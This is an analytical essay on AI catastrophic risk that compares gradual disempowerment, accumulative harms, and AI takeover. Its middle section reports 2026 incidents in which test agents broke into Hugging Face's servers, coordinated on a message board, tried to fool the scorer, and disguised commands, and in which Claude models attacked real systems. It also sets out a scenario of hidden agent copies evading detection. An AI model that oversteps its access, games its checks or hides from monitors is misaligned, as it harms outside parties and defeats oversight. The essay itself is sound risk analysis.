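Current evidence about jobs is hard to interpret. Job losses in a single occupation could come from ordinary automation or from the early stages of something larger. Rising wages wouldn't distinguish the two either, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow at first and then collapse shortly before automation is complete. A years-long fall in labour's share of the whole economy, with displaced workers failing to find new kinds of work, would be more informative.

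Evidence about delegation is also at an early stage. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real use of AI assistants and describes patterns of disempowerment in individual users. It suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well, people could lose influence while they still have jobs. However, deferring to an assistant isn't harmful in itself, and overreliance by individuals is weak evidence that a society is losing control of its institutions.

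### Many small harms and one shock

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another slow route to catastrophe. Under Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis, AI causes many less severe harms that weaken society over time, until some shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. These harms include manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance, job losses and the erosion of trust. The more usual "decisive" hypothesis is that AI causes one abrupt disaster.

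Suppose that fraud using cloned voices has made people suspicious of their banks, and fake news reports have made them suspicious of official statements. A cyberattack then stops card payments for three days. The government asks people to stay calm, but nobody believes it, and they rush to withdraw their savings. Ten years earlier, when people still trusted their banks and government, the same attack might have been only a nuisance.

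Institutions break down in this scenario, whereas in the one Kulveit and colleagues fear, they may work very efficiently while people matter less and less to them. This difference matters for the counterfactual test because AI isn't necessary for a collapse. Fraud, propaganda and unemployment existed before AI, and states have fallen after long periods of decline. AI could add to all of these harms at once, which makes the accumulative risk an amplified one. Its size is very hard to estimate because that requires knowing how the harms interact and how quickly societies repair the damage.

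Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes things worse. They describe a society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition, which would be unusual, because people who expect to lose their livelihoods organise and politicians seek their votes. Jedlička therefore expects major social conflict over AI, possibly before the technology can do what people fear. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but the outcome could still be bad, because conflict can do great damage and the side that wants more automation may win.

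### Owners, voters and honest advisers

Unlike the horses that engines replaced, people can vote and own the companies and data centres. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the human owners of capital, who could use AI to invest it well. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, adds that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI.

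Ownership protects people only if the state enforces it and their assets keep pace with the economy. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages but lost power to entrepreneurs. Suppose a family's wealth grows by 5 percent a year while the economy grows by 20 percent. After twenty years the family is about 2.7 times as rich, but its share of the economy has fallen by 93 percent. AI advisers could help by moving the money into faster-growing businesses, but that wouldn't help the many people who have nothing to invest.

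People can also keep formal authority after losing real power. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, but he doesn't decide how to spend them. However, the example partly supports the other side, because the Crown lost much of its power through a civil war, the execution of Charles I and the revolution of 1688. People with real power usually notice when someone is taking it away and fight to keep it.

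*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose their influence. Its main objection is that the heads of the leading states and AI companies would keep theirs, so the result would be an extreme concentration of power among humans. This objection succeeds against the claim that everyone would be disempowered. But most people could still lose their influence, and a few could come to rule without anyone breaking the law or setting out to take over.

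AI that does what people ask could also warn them that they are about to lose control. A handful of leaders with honest and extremely capable AI advisers could then agree to stop. But knowing about a danger doesn't remove the pressure to compete. An adviser might correctly tell every chief executive that replacing all human managers will be bad for society, and each might still do it for fear that a rival will do it first. It also matters whom the AI serves, since a system that faithfully follows a ministry's instructions may do nothing for the citizens the ministry ignores.

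The same essay also makes the best case it can for the opposing view, using a scenario with about twenty leading AI companies and several competing powers. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term dangers, so companies sell it. People who object use AI less, fall behind and become a shrinking minority. The essay calls this case more convincing than expected. It still estimates that, if AI reliably did what people wanted, a future in which every human lost power would be about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. By contrast, Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate of a 50 percent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. Both numbers are personal judgements with no track record to support them.

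A slow danger gives people time to respond, though how much depends on the speed of AI progress, and they will understand the danger better once it has begun. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to a century in which people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Waiting is also riskier when the harm weakens people's means of correcting it, as it would if strikes no longer hurt employers.

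Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the process now, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP and of major corporate decisions. They also propose taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps because companies and countries that ignored them would gain an advantage. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

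### Old trends and a new condition

Some companies manipulate their customers, some officials work to meet a target instead of serving the public, and some rulers have little need of their citizens' taxes. These old problems are amplified risks because AI could make them worse, even if it can't do everything. A modest increase in each could affect billions of people.

No society has been able to run indefinitely without human work. Slave owners and dictators have ignored what people wanted, but they depended on those people's labour, and that sometimes gave their victims a way to resist. AI could end that dependence only if it replaced people in nearly all roles, including policing, repairing machines and building new ones. The permanent disempowerment of all humanity is therefore a new risk, and its probability without AI is close to zero.

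AI is already taking over a growing range of mental work, and competition gives companies and governments a clear reason to use it. There is much less evidence that owners and voters would fail to defend themselves, and almost none that the loss of human influence would be permanent. If people kept control of the police, the power supply and the courts, they could still reverse much of the automation, though at a high economic cost.

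## AI systems acting against their operators

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told them to. The damage was small, but some researchers fear a much worse event of the same kind, in which AI systems take control from humanity and nobody can stop them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

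OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks, in each of which an AI agent has to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and it ran each agent on its own isolated virtual computer. But the agents reached the internet and set up a shared message board, although they were supposed to work alone. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated afterwards. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

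The agents obtained working Hugging Face logins on 10 July and spread through several groups of the company's servers over the weekend. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company blamed an autonomous AI agent system but could not name the model behind it. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated, according to Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*.

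OpenAI found out on 19 July, when a security alert flagged unusual activity on its own network. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. The company connected the two attacks the next day and publicly admitted its part on 21 July.

The agents took a limited amount of private data and many passwords and keys. They also copied some private test data to a public page. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public, but it had to rebuild servers and replace credentials. OpenAI found that the agents had also entered four accounts on other online services.

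The investigators found that the most common reason the agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had first said that the models were looking for the answers to the test, but within four hours the agents had worked out how to derive the right answer to any task without solving it. They had also read the research paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded that the scorer would check how they got each answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

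OpenAI locked away the unreleased model that did most of the hacking. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had never before paused development over safety. OpenAI said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face alone, because it had also concluded that Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

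The company now monitors far more of its research, which uses computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of the computing power being monitored. The company expects staff to stop an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false.

### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents, in which Claude models attacked real systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library of programs, and 15 outside systems installed it.

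Anthropic first said that Claude had believed the simulation story, but later withdrew that explanation. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model admitted more often that it might do harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and recklessness. In a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, agents went beyond their task and "took sustained action against real people". The institute suspended its riskiest hacking tests for several weeks.

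Milder cases also happened outside hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, reaching data behind a fee or access code, and bypassing limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic judged the harm minimal but cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

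A human intruder could have done everything the agents did at Hugging Face, and a prankster could have sent the police a false tip. By the counterfactual test, these are old harms. In the AI cases, however, no person intended the harm, so fear of prison or retaliation, which restrains criminals and governments, does nothing to prevent it.

### Older things that escaped control

The Morris worm is the closest precedent in computing. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine. He said he had meant it to spread quietly. But he had made it install itself one time in seven even on computers that already appeared to have a copy, and the copies piled up until the machines became unusable. It reached perhaps 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet. A friend of Morris sent an anonymous warning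 with instructions for stopping it, but the network was too clogged to deliver the message in time.

The worm escaped its author's control, but it could only repeat the few methods he had given it. Programmers worked these out within about a day, and closing the same few security holes stopped every copy. The agents in July 2026 could change their methods. When OpenAI repaired the system that held an earlier message board, it wiped the board without realising its importance. Agents had a new one running by 8 July, the day OpenAI finished the repair.

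Organisations can escape control through planning. Economists call it a principal-agent problem when someone acts on another's behalf but has different aims and is hard to monitor. In 1931 officers of Japan's Kwantung Army blew up a section of railway in Manchuria, blamed the Chinese and occupied the region without their government's approval. Until 2016, staff at the American bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for, because managers judged staff by sales targets. Like the agents in the test, they pursued the targets instead of the purpose behind them.

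But armies and banks are made up of people, who can refuse, resign or talk to a reporter. Wells Fargo employees, for example, described the pressure to the *Los Angeles Times* in 2013. AI agents sometimes refuse too. Some agents on the July message board called the attack unethical and left, and a few sabotaged a transfer of private data. Their objections didn't stop the others, and OpenAI doesn't describe any that alerted a person.

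Industrial accidents can happen without anyone intending harm. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Engineers guard against such disasters with several barriers, assuming that faults occur at random. A barrier with a flaw that a random fault would hit one time in 10,000 gives good protection if faults are rare. But an AI agent can search for the flaw deliberately. If it makes 10,000 independent attempts, each with a one in 10,000 chance of success, it has about a 63 percent chance of finding the flaw, and a clever agent needs fewer attempts. An agent that finds the flaw can then tell others about it.

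### What a catastrophe would require

For AI systems to take permanent control from people, five things would have to be true together:

1. The systems have aims that their operators don't want.
2. They can plan towards those aims for a long time and hide what they are doing.
3. They obtain computing power, money and other resources.
4. They resist attempts to correct them or shut them down.
5. They are powerful enough to prevail over everyone who tries to stop them.

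Training can produce unwanted aims. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the July attack partly to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the developers didn't intend. During one of the training runs behind the unreleased model, the model tried to cheat more often by probing forbidden parts of the system, and the training reinforced these attempts. Agents also took on each other's aims. Some dropped their own tasks to collect logins for what they called the "swarm", and some volunteered to end their runs early, at the risk of failing, so the others could learn how the scorer reacted.

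All this still served the narrow purpose of passing a test. Anthropic likewise found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents. A takeover would require an AI to have a goal that lasts beyond its task and is broad enough that controlling people would help achieve it.

Many researchers expect that a broad aim would be enough to make an AI system seek power, because power and resources help with almost anything. This idea is called instrumental convergence. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider the objection that extreme power-seeking has costs, and that a system may do better with methods suited to its particular goal. For example, someone who wants to win at chess gains more from studying openings than from seizing a government. They reply that a capable enough system could use such methods and seek power too, and that developers have strong incentives to build AI with open-ended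 goals, such as maximising profit, for which more power is always useful.

They also reply that disempowering humanity would take little effort for a system far superior to people. That may be true, but it assumes the last item on the list. Another objection is that AI may act on separate habits, each triggered by a particular situation, instead of pursuing one consistent goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that such a system could still learn to plan, because planning is useful for many tasks. They consider the argument credible but say that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

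There is now little doubt that AI agents can plan. The July agents divided up the work and ran research projects that lasted for days, with new agents picking up where others had stopped. In more than 7 percent of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined, an agent had deliberately disguised one command as another. These attempts were easy to notice, and the agents' attempts to edit old records failed during the period the investigators covered. The agents were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. But people read the same records, so a method that fools the scorer could also fool an investigator.

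Another problem is that models may behave better when they suspect a test, so the more often they suspect one, the less their good behaviour proves. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in British government testing, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96 percent of cases. This doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result, and nobody has shown that it was hiding bad intentions.

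Developers therefore rely heavily on monitors, often other AI models that read an agent's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, find that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One of Anthropic's monitors failed on the Mythos 5 case because, like the model whose reasoning it read, it concluded that the targets were simulated. Nobody has yet seen a model conceal an aim of its own from people over months of real work.

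For resources, the agents in July had OpenAI's computers and stolen logins. Both depended on the company not noticing, and once it stopped the tests, the agents had nothing to run on. To escape for long, a model would have to copy itself to other machines, keep them running, and probably pay for them. In one small example of how hard paying can still be, Mythos 5 tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, failed, and had to look for a free alternative.

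There is least evidence for resistance to correction. The agents rebuilt their message board, but they seem to have been trying to finish the test, not to defend themselves. No model in these incidents prevented its developers from shutting it down. One Claude model stopped its attack as soon as it recognised that the target was real, although it carried on in most of the reruns. It would be more worrying if a model hid a fault so that people never knew to correct it. Anthropic has analysed how a model working inside an organisation might tamper with the organisation's decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research.

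No AI system today could overpower humanity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded in February that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. The summer's incidents, which came after the report, are further evidence of that improvement, but they don't show that current systems have the abilities needed for a loss of control.

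Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, has described how the missing power could come from people. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) imagines agents that keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company and weaken the systems meant to detect them. The company keeps supplying computing power and building better models, which the hidden group recruits. As staff hand over more work, the group comes to control the company. This also exposes governments and armies that depend on the company's products.

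Cotra wrote in August that agents would probably be able to set up such a hidden operation within six months. She put the July attack "more than 50%" of the way from the cheating of early 2026 to a full takeover. The figure is her judgement of how far agents' cooperation, ambition and deception have progressed, not a probability. The early steps of her scenario resemble what the July agents did, but the later ones have no precedent and depend on governments and armies giving AI systems critical work that they could still leave to people.

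### Less time to correct mistakes

In late May, one of OpenAI's teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. OpenAI did not act properly on these first warnings for nearly eight weeks, until an alert on 19 July led to the shutdown. Such a delay becomes more dangerous as models improve faster, and AI is now helping to improve them.

METR tracks this with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers testers can check. At that rate, the horizon grows by about 40 percent during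 an eight-week delay. If AI made progress twice as fast, the horizon would double in that time, and staff might be investigating one model's behaviour when a much more capable one was already in training.

There is some evidence that AI already speeds up progress that much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusually close access to the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that progress is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) AI research done by AI probably accounts for most of the increase. METR cautions that much of the evidence can plausibly be read in several ways. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most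 of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

Google DeepMind gave a more cautious account in October. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

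Both accounts could be right about their own companies. If writing code takes 40 percent of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job still takes 64 percent as long, so research is only about 1.6 times faster. The rest of the job depends on choosing what to try and understanding the results, and AI is weaker at both. METR asked models to design new tests for its staff to use, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the staff judged none of them useful. If models get better at this kind of judgement, the main obstacle to much faster progress could disappear quickly.

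Faster research could also help with safety. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. That would help catch problems sooner, provided the checking models don't share the fault they are looking for. The July agents readily took instructions from each other, which is a reason to doubt that this condition would hold.

### Extinction or a normal technology

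Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect that AI much more capable than people would kill everyone. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) starts from the fact that developers train AI instead of designing it piece by piece. Training selects for behaviour that scores well, but it doesn't guarantee that the AI has the aims its developers intended. Similarly, evolution gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy, and people then invented sweeteners that supply none. The book argues that a superhuman AI with an equally odd aim would use the Earth's resources for it, and that people would die as a side effect or be killed because they might build a rival AI.

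They also argue that developers can't fix this by trial and error. A model too weak to win has a reason to behave well, so its behaviour doesn't show what it would do once it could win. The first real test comes when a model is able to win, and humanity has to pass that test. They therefore want governments to stop the development of more powerful AI everywhere.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University take nearly the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They argue that organisations give a new system important responsibilities only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, so a badly flawed system should fail long before it controls anything vital. They consider a catastrophe from misaligned AI highly speculative. They think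 people can contain accidents with methods other industries already use, such as limited permissions, monitoring, audits and automatic cut-offs, without first perfecting an AI's aims.

The July attack gives each side some support. As Yudkowsky and Soares would predict, OpenAI's training had encouraged what the agents did, even though nobody at the company chose it. But the agents' aim was trivial, and they didn't wait until they could win. Their carelessness gave people the kind of warning that Yudkowsky and Soares fear will never come.

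Ordinary precautions would also have helped a great deal. OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, and that models were over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding computers when run with ordinary ChatGPT's instructions and controls. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. This evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

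Their argument is also weak because it assumes that people decide when a system gets more access, and in July the agents took it themselves. OpenAI had good monitors but didn't apply them to these tests. Known methods protect people only if companies use them every time, and a company in a hurry has reasons not to. Cheap isolation and monitoring can probably contain the models of 2026. The main dispute is whether they could contain a system better at finding flaws than every human engineer, and no experiment on today's models can settle it.

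Others take a position between these and think the danger is serious but neither certain nor remote. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. OpenAI and Anthropic have joined other leading companies in a public letter on "pacing" AI development. Both have paused some training, but neither is stopping, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Pausing briefly makes sense if a few months of extra safety work can substantially reduce the risk. It is much too little if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, and an expensive delay if Narayanan and Kapoor are.

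### A new risk of disputed size

A permanent loss of human control to something with no human members is a new risk in the strict sense, because its probability without AI is zero. This is true whether its probability with AI is one in two or one in a million. AI systems could plan ahead, hide from investigators and change their methods when people tried to stop them, which was not possible in any earlier accident. They could also take control without human followers, whom every earlier conqueror needed. Mentioning AI in a risk's description is not enough to make the risk new. If the outcome is described only as "an accident kills billions of people", a false nuclear alarm could already cause it.

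The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has tried to estimate that chance by multiplying the steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) he considered the period up to 2070 and gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands its situation and has advanced abilities | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
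| Making it safe is much harder than making an unsafe version that people want to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in harmful ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Yudkowsky objects to such calculations because people tend to give each step in a long list a moderate probability, which makes the product small. If both 40 percent figures were 80 percent, the product would be about 21 percent. The incidents of 2026 are a reason to raise the first 40 percent figure, because two leading companies found dangerous behaviour that their own checks had missed. They are much weaker evidence about the second, because people regained control within days or weeks in every case.

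## The cases compared

The table lists 14 outcomes for the six threat models because four of the models received different verdicts for different actors or degrees of harm. The last column rates the evidence that AI makes each outcome possible or more likely.

| Outcome | Who could cause it without AI | Missing ingredient | What AI supplies | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear war** | Nine nuclear states | A decision to fire | Pressure to act fast, new reasons for war | Amplified | Weak: war games with no human comparison |
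| **Cyberattack:** mass fraud and extortion | Criminals | Labour | Cheap labour | Amplified | Good on abilities, poor on total losses |
| $10 billion worm from a small group | Capable states | Elite exploits, skilled staff | Both | Newly accessible | Strong in tests, no real case |
| Worm that defeats all known countermeasures | Nobody | A way to adapt to each computer | An AI agent inside the worm | New | Weak: laboratory prototype |
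| **Pandemic:** known pathogen, specialists | The same specialists | Time, reliable results | Faster work, fewer mistakes | Amplified | Moderate for planning, none for laboratory work |
| Known pathogen, novices | Some governments and specialists | Expert judgement, practical skill, materials | Judgement, some help with skill | Newly accessible | Good for advice, weak for laboratory work |
| Pathogen beyond existing methods | Nobody | A design | Possibly the design | New | Weak: viruses that infect bacteria |
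| **Seizure of power:** self-coup | Leaders in office | Obedient officials and soldiers | Surveillance, substitute officials | Amplified | Good for surveillance, otherwise weak |
| Coup by a company head | Generals and presidents | Troops | Secretly loyal systems | Newly accessible | Weak: tests of simpler hidden aims |
| Coup in a large state with almost no participants | Nobody | Willing soldiers | Armed machines that obey | New | Very weak: armies lack the machines |
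| Rule that nothing can end | Nobody | Followers who never defect or die | Machine enforcement | New | Very weak |
| **Gradual loss of influence:** institutions that neglect people | Companies, officials, rulers | Independence from people's work | Part of that independence | Amplified | Moderate but disputed |
| Permanent disempowerment of humanity | Nobody | An economy and state that run without people | Replacements in nearly every role | New | Weak |
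| **AI systems take permanent control** | Nobody | A non-human actor that can plan | The actor itself | New | Moderate for early steps, none for the last |

The evidence is weakest for the new risks, partly because an outcome that nobody could have caused has no past cases to study.

### People who were scarce or might refuse

Most of these outcomes used to require many people, who were hard to find or might have refused. A worm needed expert programmers, and a coup needed soldiers. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei explains two different dangers this way. He fears that AI will give the ability to make biological weapons to people who so far have had only the motive, and that it will free dictators from relying on human subordinates, who often limit how much harm they will do.

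Suppose that one person in a million wants to kill on a huge scale and one in 10,000 has the skill. If the two are unrelated, a world of 8 billion people contains, on average, fewer than one person with both. If AI raises the share of people with the skill to one in 100, about 80 people have both.

People who could carry out a biological attack might still not attempt one, because it could infect them and might take months of patient work. Amodei considers this the best objection to his own view. He replies that motives can change and that organised terrorists are often patient. The materials may also be easier to get than they seem. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 DNA suppliers filled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu.

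O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, call a diverse and imperfectly loyal workforce a significant safeguard against tyranny. They use "AI henchmen" to mean systems that obey their masters and treat the law only as a risk to be managed. Human officials may refuse an illegal order out of conscience, but also because they could go to prison or lose a lawsuit. In one of the paper's examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, but might have nobody to sue if an AI system running the prison did the same.

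O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to refuse illegal orders, so that such orders could still be refused after AI replaces people. But *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) points out that people sometimes disagree about which orders a subordinate should refuse. Developers would have to settle those disagreements in advance.

Nuclear war mostly doesn't fit this explanation. Nuclear states already have crews trained to fire, and hold back largely because they fear retaliation. AI could weaken that fear without replacing anyone, for example by making submarines easier to find. The explanation applies only to people like Stanislav Petrov, who doubted his computer's warning in 1983. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether military AI can leave room for human disobedience. It suggests that countries might do best to insist that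 their enemies keep humans in control. This makes sense, because an enemy officer who might refuse to fire protects the country he is aiming at.

The explanation also fails for a pathogen that no expert could have designed, because AI would not be replacing anyone. It explains only part of an AI takeover, in which AI would be the conqueror as well as the followers. It works best for gradual disempowerment, where the harm comes from replacing people.

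### Changing the year, the actor and the scale

How we classify the risk from worms depends most on the baseline year. Amateurs could release huge worms in the early 2000s, so against that baseline AI would only amplify the risk from a lone hacker. By 2021 they mostly couldn't, so against a 2021 baseline the risk is newly accessible. Against a December 2026 baseline, AI might again only amplify it, if some small groups can already get enough help from existing models. The classification of the risk from novices and pathogens changes less, since the Active Site trial found no significant overall benefit from AI. The six new risks stay new against all these baselines, because no existing AI is known to make any of them possible.

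How far ahead one looks can matter as much as the baseline year. Amodei describes "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Possibly nothing on Earth could digest them, so they could spread uncontrollably and, in the worst case, destroy all other life. Scientists reported in 2024 that mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within one to a few decades. If a much more capable AI helped someone make them within five years, the risk would be new over the next five years but only amplified over the next fifty, since people might have made them without AI by then. The same could be true of other AI-designed pathogens.

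Changing the actor mainly affects the newly accessible risks. The worm counts as an amplified risk if a capable state releases it instead of a gang, and so does the coup if a president attempts it instead of a company head. The size of the country also matters, as Bob Denard's coup in the Comoros showed.

Changing the scale can also change a verdict. One-party rule and governments that neglect their people are old dangers, but permanent versions of either would be new. If nuclear war had to kill everyone to count, it would not be in the table, because RAND found no plausible way that it could, even with AI.

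Nuclear war that leaves survivors is an old risk on any baseline since the Cold War. An AI takeover counts as new on any recent baseline, but only if it is specified as permanent.

### How wording can decide the verdict

Every detail added to a description excludes some past events, which is why a mid-air collision can look old or new depending on how it is described. If a broadly described outcome is impossible without AI, so is every narrower version of it. The best evidence that a risk is new is therefore that it looks new even when described broadly, and the best evidence that it is old is that it looks old even when described narrowly.

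Some historical comparisons fail that second check. Chin compares a sudden loss of control over AI with the Chilean army's coup in 1973, and a gradual loss of control with the "flash crash" of 2010. In the crash, automated trading helped erase almost $1 trillion from the value of American shares, which recovered within half an hour. These events are precedents only if they are described very broadly, such as "an organised opponent quickly defeats a government" or "a system that people adopted gradually fails suddenly". Chin acknowledges that humans carried out the coup and that nobody died or lost their autonomy in the crash. The comparisons help explain how control can fail, but they don't show that the AI versions are old risks.

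Dividing up harms raises a similar problem. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, observes that one could count Monday's disinformation and Tuesday's as separate harms, and recommends dividing harms in whatever way is natural and useful. This is sensible, but it gives a lot of freedom to someone who already wants a particular verdict.

A stricter rule is to describe the harm by how many people suffer it, what they lose and for how long, and to describe the attacker by their resources. The description leaves out the tool and the method, because people in a blackout lose the same thing whoever or whatever wrote the malicious code, and because mentioning AI would make every risk new by definition.

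This rule would change some verdicts in the table. A coup with almost no participants would be reclassified as newly accessible, because generals with willing troops can already take over a large country and inflict the same loss on its citizens. An adaptive worm would count as new only if it did more damage, or did it for longer, than any state could manage without AI. A designed pathogen would likewise have to be worse than anything a government weapons programme could have made. Permanent dictatorship, permanent disempowerment and AI takeover would all still count as new, but as three routes to the same loss, because in each case people could never again change how they are governed.

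People planning defences need to know how a harm would be caused, and they can find this in a threat model, but whether anyone could already cause the harm is a separate question. The rule does allow for whether a human or a machine is in charge when that changes what people lose. For example, a machine, unlike a human dictator, might not need breathable air.

### How one catastrophe can lead to another

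Bales mainly argues that studying harms one at a time can miss much of the danger. In a "polycrisis", AI causes several harms that interact, so their combined effect is much worse than the sum of their separate effects. He argues that a polycrisis could lead to an existential catastrophe, but claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate.

The harms could make each other worse by weakening society's ability to respond. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest, and rich people who can buy protection may see little reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong. Repeated emergencies also use up money and staff. In Britain, for example, Covid left hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks. Suppose a pandemic alone would kill 200,000 people and a cyberattack on hospitals alone would kill 5,000. If both happened in the same month and killed 260,000,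 the combination would have caused the extra 55,000 deaths.

Harms can also make each other less likely. In one small example, OpenAI paused some training and monitored far more of its research after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Bales mentions that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation, but he sets such effects aside because he is looking for the worst cases. His argument therefore shows how a polycrisis could happen, but not whether AI's harms would make each other worse on balance.

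Kasirzadeh imagines a polycrisis in 2040. A cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents, economies crash, and people who no longer trust official information riot. Regional conflicts then grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is much more connected. Covid, for example, began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks can spread, but weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because most of those economies later recovered.

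A new hazard can also do its damage through an old one. Amodei gives cyberattacks less attention than biology, partly because they are much less likely to kill people. That is reasonable for a cyberattack on its own, but a would-be dictator could use one to silence a parliament's communications, and an AI system could use one to steal the computing power it needs to keep running. Once in control, the dictator or the AI might not need advanced weapons. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* points out that many past genocides required only simple technology once the killers had control.

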